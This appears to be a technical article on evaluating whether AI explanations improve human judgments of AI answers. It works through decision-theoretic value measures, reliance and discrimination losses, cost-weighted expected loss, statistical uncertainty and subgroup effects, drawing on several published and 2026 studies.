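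A decision task here consists of the actions a person can choose, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before the person looks at the case. When someone judges an AI answer, the actions are accepting and rejecting it, and the states are that it is correct or that it is wrong.

### An example

Suppose an AI translates 1,000 product descriptions, 700 of them correctly, and editors accept or reject each translation. Accepting a correct translation earns the company \$1, accepting a wrong one costs it \$2, and rejecting either earns nothing.

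The editors' one useful clue is whether every number and name in the original also appears in the translation. All of them appear in 600 translations, and 540 of these are correct. At least one is missing from the other 400, and 160 of these are correct. The explanation highlights each number and name in both texts.

| | Correct translations accepted | Wrong translations accepted | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
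| Accepting everything | 700 | 300 | \$100 |
| Editors without the explanation | 530 | 170 | \$190 |
| Editors with the explanation | 555 | 145 | \$265 |
| Accepting only complete matches | 540 | 60 | \$420 |

Guo and colleagues define three values. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the cases:

$$R_X - R_\varnothing = 420 - 100 = 320$$

Here $R_X$ is the best possible payoff for someone who examines each case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the best possible payoff for someone who doesn't. This value is the same for every explanation. If it is tiny, no explanation can help much, and researchers can find this out before they recruit participants.

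The human-complementary value is the part of the possible payoff that people do not already capture:

$$R_X - R_{A^H} = 420 - 190 = 230$$

$R_{A^H}$ is the best payoff an ideal reasoner can get from seeing only the decisions people made without the explanation. In this example, the reasoner can do no better than copy the editors. If the editors had reliably accepted the bad translations and rejected the good ones, the reasoner would reverse their decisions, because even terrible decisions can contain information about which translations are good.

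The behavioral value is the measured effect of showing the explanation, here $265 - 190 = 75$ dollars. The explanation therefore gave the editors about a third of what they were missing. Judgment accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, but we can't tell from those figures alone how much room for improvement there was.

The same calculation works for the exam experiment, where a right judgment counts as one point. A perfect mathematician would judge every answer correctly, while someone who accepted every answer would be right half the time, so the theoretic value is 50 percentage points. The answer-only group was right in 53.8% of its judgments, which left about 46 points to gain. Two-sided explanations added 6.6 points, a seventh of the possible gain.

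### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

As an earlier section mentioned, an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation that an algorithm produced from the case and the AI answer. The reason is that the case $x$ and the answer $\hat{y}$ already determine the explanation $z$, so seeing it cannot change the probability of any state $s$:

$$\Pr(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = \Pr(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

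If the reasoner's probabilities stay the same, so do the decision and the payoff. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot make it more useful for any decision. By the same logic, the AI's prediction adds nothing for a reasoner who has all the information the AI had. The result does not apply if the explanation includes new information, such as a web page the reasoner has not seen.

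Real people overlook things. An editor who skims a long description may not notice that a number is missing, and highlights make the gap easier to find. Other people understand the evidence but act on it inconsistently, perhaps because they are in a hurry. An explanation may help them check whether the AI's prediction makes sense. But Guo and colleagues argue that people need some prior knowledge to benefit. An editor who does not know that a missing number is a bad sign will not know what to do with the highlights. To help that editor, the explanation would have to state directly how likely the answer is to be correct.

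Extra information can lead people to make worse decisions, although it never hurts an ideal reasoner. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens when people treat AI advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a scan raises the doctor's estimate to 80%. An AI that has seen only the same scan also estimates 80%. The right estimate is still 80%, but a doctor who counts the scan twice will arrive at 94%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 90%, that doctor will treat a patient who should not be treated.

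In the model, AI advice makes decisions worse when the harm from double counting exceeds the value of what the AI adds. If the AI and the person share a moderate amount of evidence, a weak AI makes decisions worse but a strong one improves them. Amin and colleagues model only recommendations, but people could also double count evidence from the case if an explanation repeats it and they mistake it for new evidence.

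### Fake hotel reviews and real opinions

Guo and colleagues estimated these values for two published studies: Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The second includes two tasks in which people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive. The behavioral values below are changes in accuracy, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

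| Reviews | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Highlighted words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotels | Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotels | Random highlights | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Books | Evidence for the AI's answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Books | Evidence for both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beer | Evidence for the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
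| Beer | Evidence for both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |

Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so even an ideal reasoner could learn nothing from them. Yet they produced a gain about two-thirds as large as the gain from real highlights. A positive behavioral value therefore doesn't show that people used the information in the explanation.

As with the real highlights, much of the gain from random highlights probably came from deference. Someone who followed predictions as often as people with random highlights did, but chose which ones at random, would be right about 67% of the time, five points better than people who saw the prediction alone. But deference may not explain all of the gain. Only two of the five groups that saw predictions followed correct ones detectably more often than wrong ones, and one of these was the group with random highlights.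 Perhaps any highlighting makes people look at the text again.

Researchers should compare real highlights with random ones to measure how much the choice of highlighted words helps. In that comparison, real highlights produce a gain of about three points, and the two intervals overlap.

Lai and Tan found that highlights slightly improved accuracy in groups that never saw the AI's prediction. These people could not defer to the AI, so their improvement is better evidence that real highlights can inform people. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" and "I" in a fake review during training, and then looked for the same pattern. Lai and Tan suspect that accuracy would not have improved without the three training reviews, which fits the argument that people need to know what a clue means before an explanation can help them use it.

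Explanations had much less room to improve people's accuracy on the beer and book reviews. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Their comparison group also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, which made it harder to improve on than the group in the hotel experiment that saw only the prediction. With this information, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, better than either they or the AI did alone. Adding explanations made no detectable difference, even when an expert wrote them.

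The explanations in the beer and book tasks contained little that people's decisions didn't already reflect. But in the hotel task, Guo and colleagues found that the real highlights and the examples each contained 26% to 39% of the information people were missing. They say their analysis would have predicted the disappointing results for beer and books. That is plausible, but they did the analysis after the results were known.

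An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. When the AI was wrong, highlighting evidence for its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews but more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

A developer could aim explanations at the information people miss. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP, a common method that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Their version scores how much each feature contributes to the information that people's unaided decisions don't reflect. In an online experiment, people who saw both versions improved more on their unaided decisions than people who saw only ordinary SHAP scores. The group that saw both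 versions also had more material, so the experiment doesn't show that replacing ordinary SHAP scores with the new ones would improve decisions more.

### Accepting too many answers or the wrong ones

The editors in the example lose \$230 compared with the ideal reasoner, partly because they accept too many translations and partly because they accept the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues, in their 2024 framework for measuring reliance, separate the two losses by asking how well an ideal reasoner would do at the same rate of acceptance.

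Without the explanation, the editors accept 700 translations. The best way to accept 700 is to take all 600 complete matches and 100 of the others, which would earn \$340. The ideal reasoner earns \$420, so accepting too many costs \$80. The editors actually earn \$190, so accepting the wrong ones costs another \$150.

With the explanation, the editors still accept 700 translations, so the first loss is unchanged, but the second falls to \$75. The explanation has made them better at telling correct translations from wrong ones without making them more cautious. Reminding them what a wrong translation costs might reduce the remaining \$80.

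In the framework, a person chooses between their own first decision and the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues divide the loss into reliance loss and discrimination loss, and measure each as a share of the largest possible gain over whichever does better alone, the person or the AI.

This changes the interpretation of another task in the study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered 20 questions from the American law school entrance exam. Bansal and colleagues were concerned that explanations led people to rely on the AI even when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than an ideal reasoner would, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

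In the hotel-review experiment, nearly everyone would have done better by always following the AI. Even a reasoner who followed it only as often as people did, but chose the best cases for doing so, would have been less accurate than the AI alone. People's own judgments could add so little that the experiment was a poor test of whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone.

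One loss can also fall while the other rises. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

### The average across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An experiment with several groups can contribute several effect sizes, so Guo and colleagues mistakenly give 370 as the number of studies.

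People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Showing people explanations made no detectable difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations. Their result is a good reason not to expect much from a typical explanation, but weaker evidence about what a good one could do, because it comes from pooling very different kinds of explanation and comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways.

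Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and rests on only 24 effect sizes.

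Feedback could well matter, because it is how people learn what a clue implies, but none of the papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Also, when people do well with both explanations and feedback, the explanations may not be the reason. In the beer-review task, participants got feedback after every review, and those who saw explanations did better than both the AI and unaided people, but so did those who saw only the AI's confidence.

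### Payoffs, limited data and private knowledge

Researchers must decide what each outcome is worth before they can calculate any of these values. If a wrong translation cost 50 cents instead of \$2, the best strategy would be to accept everything, which would earn \$550, and the theoretic value would be zero. The explanation would still raise the editors' payoff from \$445 to \$482.50, because they reject too many good translations without it. Guo and colleagues regard a behavioral value above the theoretic value as a sign of a badly designed task. Here, telling the editors to accept everything would help them more than the explanation would.

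When the payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a person might switch between actions, and taking the smallest value. This can be too pessimistic. In the translation example, the clue is useful only to someone whose threshold for accepting is between a 40% and a 90% chance that the translation is correct. The smallest value is therefore zero, although the clue is worth \$320 with the original payoffs. It would make more sense to consider only thresholds editors might plausibly use. The full range is more useful for comparing two explanations, because one that contains more information at every threshold is more informative whatever the payoffs.

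The ideal payoff is also hard to estimate from limited data. If every review in a dataset is different, a reasoner who has seen the right answer for each one will appear perfect, even if the text doesn't reveal the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar reviews and check that the reasoner does about as well on data held back for testing. But grouping can discard information, so the estimate may be too low.

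The estimate of the theoretic value may also remain too high. For hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues report that people's accuracy without explanations was about 0.1 above the baseline, or a fifth of the theoretic value, which must therefore be about 0.5. Half of the reviews were fake, so the baseline is 0.5 and the ideal reasoner would be right nearly 100% of the time. That is hard to believe because, as Lai and Tan point out, someone could post a fake review by copying a genuine one word for word.

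Finally, people may know things that the dataset lacks. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, and an editor may know which terms a client prefers. People with such knowledge could exceed the best payoff achievable from the recorded data. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving the ideal reasoner people's decisions as well as the data. If the payoff rises, people must have known something the data lacked, and the higher payoff becomes the new estimated maximum. But the test can detect only knowledge that affected those decisions. If a doctor noticed a symptom and ignored it, an explanation that prompted the doctor to take it seriously could be worth more than the estimated maximum.

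## Combining the measures into one assessment

Two explanations can lead to the same judgment accuracy but to different mistakes. Which one is better then depends on what each mistake costs and how often the AI will be wrong in use. A developer who has to choose between explanations could combine the measures in six steps:

1. Name the decision, and estimate how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.
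2. Measure H and F with each explanation and in an answer-only group.
3. Calculate the expected loss at the AI accuracy expected in use.
4. Compare it with the loss from accepting everything and from rejecting everything.
5. Check how much of the difference could be chance, how long people take, and whether the results hold for different people, problems and mistakes.
6. Use ratings to find out what is wrong with an explanation, but not to rank explanations.

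The exam experiment illustrates most of these steps. The loss calculations below use published figures from the paper by Palod and colleagues, but are not in the paper itself.

### The cost of each mistake

For a nurse checking the dose of a drug, accepting a wrong answer could harm a patient, while rejecting a correct one might only mean a phone call to the pharmacy. For someone choosing a film, the two mistakes cost about the same. Let $k$ be the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. The expected loss per answer is then

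$$L = p(1-H) + k(1-p)F$$

where $p$ is AI accuracy. The first term covers correct answers that people reject, and the second covers wrong answers that they accept. One unit of loss is the cost of rejecting one correct answer. Accepting everything loses $k(1-p)$ per answer, and rejecting everything loses $p$.

The table shows the loss per 100 answers if the AI is right 90% of the time and H and F are the same as in the exam experiment.

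| | $k=1$ | $k=7$ | $k=11$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.1 | 73.6 | 95.3 | 144.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 29.2 | 64.0 | 87.2 | 139.4 |
| Two-sided explanation | 33.8 | 61.9 | 80.7 | 122.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 35.7 | 66.3 | 86.7 | 132.6 |
| Reasoning trace | 27.9 | 60.3 | 81.9 | 130.5 |
| Accepting everything | 10.0 | 70.0 | 110.0 | 200.0 |
| Rejecting everything | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

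Each column has a different winner: accepting everything, then the trace, then two-sided explanations, then rejecting everything.

To find where two explanations tie, we can set their losses equal. Two-sided explanations beat one-sided ones when

$$k > \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{H_{\text{one}}-H_{\text{two}}}{F_{\text{one}}-F_{\text{two}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{6.3}{11.1}.$$

If the AI is right half the time, this means $k$ must be above 0.57. If it is right 90% of the time, $k$ must be above 5.1, but accepting every AI decision still works better than using either kind of explanation until $k$ reaches about 5.5.

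With all the options available and an AI that is right 90% of the time, accepting everything is best for $k$ up to 4.9, the trace is best from 4.9 to 9.3, two-sided explanations are best from 9.3 to 13, and rejecting everything is best above 13. One-sided explanations are never best, because people who read the trace accepted slightly more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The summary and the answer alone are never best either, because two-sided explanations did better on both H and F.

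If the AI is right only half the time, all these boundaries are one-ninth as high. The trace and two-sided explanations then tie at a $k$ of about 1. The participants' bonus made both mistakes equally costly, so the two explanations were almost equally good in the experiment.

These people are worth consulting only when $k$ is between 4.9 and 13. The range is narrow because they could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. Fingerprint examiners who accept 77% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones would be worth consulting for any $k$ between 2.4 and 58.

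### Time and changes in behaviour

The calculation should also include the time spent checking. When $k$ is 7, checking 100 answers with the trace saves 9.7 units compared with accepting them all. If rejecting a correct answer costs \$5, the saving is just under 50 cents per answer, which pays for about a minute of work at \$30 an hour. Palod and colleagues expected their experiment to take about 20 minutes, or up to two and a half minutes per problem. At that speed, checking would cost more than it saved.

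The table is also based on people behaving the same with a better AI, which they probably won't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, but raised fewer false alarms. In one of its studies, people missed over half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets. If wrong AI answers are the targets, both H and F should rise as the AI improves. A developer could use the table to pick the two best candidates, then retest them at a realistic error rate.

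People might also change their behaviour if they knew the loss from each kind of error. At a $k$ of 11, readers of the trace lose 81.9 units per 100 answers. With the same ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones but the best threshold for this $k$, they would lose about 76. That reduction of about 6 units is much larger than the 1.2 units gained by switching to two-sided explanations.

### What a fixed index hides

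A score that combines H and F usually implies a value of $k$, even though a developer may be reluctant to choose one. Judgment accuracy sets $k$ to 1. Balanced accuracy gives H and $1-F$ equal weight, which sets $k$ to $p/(1-p)$. If the AI is right 90% of the time, balanced accuracy therefore counts accepting a wrong answer as nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99. Either value could suit some decision, but both follow from the AI's accuracy and were not chosen for a particular decision.

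An index that includes ratings can do worse. Suppose we average three percentages for each explanation in the exam experiment: judgment accuracy, the share of accepted answers that were correct, and the share of responses that called the explanation helpful. One-sided explanations score highest (65.8), followed by two-sided explanations (64.0), the summary (58.9) and the trace (58.3). Yet one-sided explanations had a lower H and a higher F than the trace. Two-sided explanations would come first if ratings made up less than about 19% of the index and the other two measures split the rest equally. But there is no obvious reason to give ratings a weight of 19% rather than the 33% they get in a simple average, and neither weight is based on how much harm mistakes do.

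The trace's low ratings are still a good reason to ask readers which passages confused them, rewrite those passages, and measure H and F again.

### How much could be chance

False trust was 6.4 points lower with two-sided explanations than in the answer-only group. Each figure comes from 110 accepted answers. If those acceptances were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.473\times0.527}{110}+\frac{0.409\times0.591}{110}} \approx 0.067$$

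or 6.7 points. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and this one is slightly smaller than its standard error.

The other measures are no more certain. Differences in d′ between two groups have a standard error of about 0.26, and the largest, between the trace and the answer alone, is 0.41. In the loss table, two-sided explanations beat one-sided ones by 2.1 units at $k = 7$, with a standard error of 7.7.

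These standard errors treat every judgment as independent, but each participant made eight. If a very trusting person accepts four wrong answers, we have learned mostly about that person, not four separate things about the explanation. When each person makes $m$ judgments and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Each participant saw four wrong answers. If a participant's responses to them had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of F would be 1.6 times as large as it would be with independent responses, and its standard error would be 26% larger.

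A mixed-effects model is a regression that can account for differences between participants and between problems. It estimates each participant's general tendency, such as being quick to accept the AI's decisions, and each problem's difficulty, along with the effect of the explanation. If a few unusually trusting people land in one group, the model can attribute part of that group's high F to them.

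Another way is to resample by participant. A computer draws 25 people at random from a group of 25, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each person's eight judgments together. It does the same for the other group and recalculates the difference between the groups. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these differences gives an interval. This works for any measure, including expected loss. However, the interval doesn't show how the results would change with different problems, which matters here because four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

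Palod and colleagues report both simple intervals and a mixed-effects model in an appendix. In the simple comparison, judgment accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Because the interval includes zero, chance could easily explain the difference. The gap was 6.6 points in the main results, which give a slightly higher accuracy for the answer-only group.

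The mixed-effects model's results are more favorable to two-sided explanations. The odds of a right judgment were 0.72 times as high in the answer-only group as with two-sided explanations (interval 0.53 to 0.97). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (1.11 to 2.70). The trace and the summary did not differ detectably from two-sided explanations on accuracy, H or F.

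These intervals look too narrow. Each of the two groups in the accuracy comparison made 192 judgments. Even if they were all independent, the interval around 0.72 would run from about 0.48 to 1.08, and allowing for differences between people and problems should normally make it wider. The same check on the ratio of 1.73 gives an interval from 0.98 to 3.04. The two results are therefore weaker evidence than the published intervals suggest. The software may have used an approximation that understates the uncertainty.

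A larger experiment could settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.3-point difference in accuracy, researchers would need about 90 people per group, or more if each person's judgments are correlated.

### People with different knowledge

An average can also hide large differences between users. Palod and colleagues report accuracy and false trust separately for problems that participants said they knew, might solve with more time, or could not solve. These percentages are consistent with the counts below, which can also be used to calculate F.

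| Group | Right when they knew the answer | Right when they might solve it | Right when they could not solve it | F, might solve (%) | F, could not solve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28 of 35 | 46 of 97 | 28 of 60 | 55 | 61 |
| One-sided explanation | 10 of 13 | 64 of 105 | 42 of 82 | 53 | 65 |
| Two-sided explanation | 8 of 13 | 57 of 89 | 51 of 90 | 33 | 61 |
| Summary of the trace | 19 of 24 | 43 of 83 | 53 of 93 | 58 | 51 |
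| Reasoning trace | 7 of 11 | 58 of 94 | 56 of 95 | 55 | 51 |

When people could not solve the problem, the trace did slightly better than two-sided explanations on both published measures. Accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with two-sided explanations, but the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it shows only that two-sided explanations had no clear advantage among these people.

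Two-sided explanations had the lowest F overall, but the last two columns show that the reduction came almost entirely from people who thought they might be able to solve the problem. They accepted 33% of the wrong answers, while people who could not solve the problem accepted 61%, the same as with the answer alone. This makes sense because readers need some knowledge of the subject to check the case against an answer.

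The gap between 33% and 61% is about 2.7 standard errors. That is fairly strong evidence for a single comparison, but the table allows many comparisons and this one stood out only after the results were in, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. If it holds up, the best type of explanation depends on the audience. With an AI that is right 90% of the time and a $k$ of 11, two-sided explanations score slightly higher than the trace for all participants together. For those who could not solve the problem, the trace would score higher by 6 units per 100 answers.

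The first column shows a problem with the overall comparison. People in the answer-only group claimed to know the answer 35 times, compared with 11 to 24 times in the other groups, and in those cases they were usually right about whether the AI was correct. A few confident people could account for the higher count, since each participant faced eight problems. Without the cases where people claimed to know the answer, the answer-only group was right 47.1% of the time, while the groups given two-sided explanations or the trace were each right 60.3% of the time.

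The advantage of two-sided explanations over the answer alone then rises to 13.2 points, with a standard error of 5.4. This is the best evidence in the experiment that explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves, and it applies to the trace as much as to two-sided explanations. It is not conclusive, because from the second problem on, people had already seen explanations, which may have made them less willing to say they knew an answer.

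Developers can also split the results by how confident the AI is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 test items on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 46 of them (38%). One form of help that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 items. On the 76 that the AI got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. A loss calculated from the AI's overall accuracy would be badly wrong for low-confidence items, so they need a separate calculation and perhaps a separate explanation.

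### Mistakes that are easy to miss

F also depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's moral judgment of a situation described in a picture and a short text, along with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the picture or text. Each participant saw only one case, which avoids the problem of repeated judgments.

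| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error (%) | Missed the error but still relied on the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 27.5 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 14.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 13.0 |

The last column counts people who missed the error and rated either their agreement with the judgment or their trust in the system at least 5 out of 7. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning.

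In an experiment with equal numbers of the three errors, people would notice 58% of them. If 80% of the errors in everyday use were missing steps, people would notice only 45%, even if they read just as carefully. This is a realistic concern because Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common flaw in reasoning from six AI models. The trace summary in the exam experiment similarly skips the calculus. Developers should therefore collect real mistakes from their own system, sort them by type, and weight the test results by how often each type occurs.

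The low figure for missing steps may be partly due to the wording of the question, which asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error." Someone who noticed a gap but thought the missing step was obvious could honestly answer no. Wording affected the results of AI models that did the same task. They found 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question and 79% when given a list of error types, with the same rate of false alarms. When asked specifically about missing steps, they found 90%, but they also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

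People's opinion of the conclusion also affected what they reported. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of participants reported an error if the AI's judgment matched the standard answer for the situation, compared with 27% if it didn't. Some of them were probably objecting to the judgment instead of the reasoning. Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors. Across sound and flawed reasoning together, 40.5% reported an error when the wording was confident, compared with 50.4% when it was cautious. Their trust hardly differed, so a developer who measured only trust would have missed this effect.

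### Two frameworks from 2026

Other researchers have proposed larger sets of measures for assessing how people work with AI. Two of these sets use records of what people decided before and after seeing the AI's answer.

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) sets out measures of whether people are ready to work with an AI system. They cover the quality of final decisions, how people used the AI's advice, any resulting harm, and changes over time. Many are familiar measures under other names. For example, "accept-on-wrong" is F, and "reliance slope" is H minus F.

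Another measure, regret, is the share of cases in which the final decision was wrong although either the person's first decision or the AI answer was right. In the worked example of 1,000 cases, at least one of the two was right in 900 cases and the final decision was right in 735, so regret is 16.5%. No one could avoid all of these mistakes, because that would require always knowing which of the two to believe.

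The most practical part of the framework links each measure to a remedy. If people accept too many wrong answers, Lee suggests letting them practise on cases where the AI fails, or requiring a second check before they accept risky advice. If they are slow to override the AI, the developer could make overriding easier. Lee also proposes measuring whether people's skill lasts from one session to the next and carries over to a new version of the AI, neither of which can be measured in a single-session study like the exam experiment.

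"AI-harm" and "changed-to-wrong" belong to different families of measures but count exactly the same cases, so an index that added them would count each mistake twice. Both also count every change from right to wrong as the AI's fault, even when the AI's answer was correct.

The formula for the "calibration gap" is the average distance between a person's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

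$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|c_j - \text{correct}_j\right|$$

Someone who is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has a gap of 0.48. Someone equally accurate who always claims to be certain has a gap of 0.40, which counts as better. Squaring the distances corrects this ranking, giving 0.24 for the first person and 0.40 for the second. Lee reports no new data and describes the framework as a starting point.

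In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues apply their measures to four studies in which medical professionals made diagnoses before and after seeing AI advice. One of the main measures, appropriate reliance, counts cases in which people adopted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. It also counts cases in which the person and the AI agreed throughout, if the person's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. Appropriate influence compares this score with the level expected by chance. The influence index measures how much people's agreement with the AI rose after they saw its advice, also allowing for chance.

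| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI (%) | 81 | 72 | 79 | 71 |
| Odds of being right with AI, relative to without | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Which study did best depends on the measure. The endoscopy study had the highest agreement and the ECG study had the highest appropriate reliance, but the AI improved decisions most in the X-ray study, which ranked third on both appropriate reliance and appropriate influence.

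The MRI study shows why appropriate reliance can be hard to interpret. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and about 80% of the time with advice, yet their appropriate reliance score was only 0.28. The AI was right 80% of the time, so the AI and the radiologist's initial answer must both have been right in at least 59% of cases. Those cases count as appropriate reliance only if the radiologist became more confident. A radiologist who was already completely sure could not become more confident, so such a case lowers the score.

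Another of Campagner and colleagues' figures overstates the benefit of the advice. They calculate that radiologists would avoid one mistake for every 19 MRI scans they read with AI help. But the radiologists changed only 6% of their decisions, and many of those changes were for the worse, so the net gain was about one more correct decision per 100 scans. The figure of 19 comes from a conversion based on how much accuracy varied between radiologists, which is much less than individual decisions vary.

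The framework is more informative about the AI's advice as a whole than about explanations. In the X-ray study, everyone who saw the AI's diagnosis also saw a heatmap. Campagner and colleagues recommend AI with explanations for junior doctors in that setting because those doctors' decisions improved, but the diagnosis alone might have helped them just as much.

The MRI study does allow a comparison, because heatmaps accompanied the advice for half of the scans. Among radiologists with low confidence, every change of mind without heatmaps was for the better, while with heatmaps more changes were for the worse than for the better. Campagner and colleagues recommend giving this group advice without heatmaps. However, the interval for the effect of such advice on these radiologists' odds of being right runs from 0.42 to 6.01. An interval that wide suggests that the group made only a few dozen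 decisions. The radiologists changed 10% of their decisions, so there may have been only a handful of changes.

Neither framework's formulas include how much worse one mistake is than the other, so a developer would still have to choose $k$ and calculate the loss. Lee's list is more useful for deciding what to record once people are using a system. Campagner and colleagues' simplest measures are the easiest to act on: how often people changed their minds, and how many of those changes were for the better.
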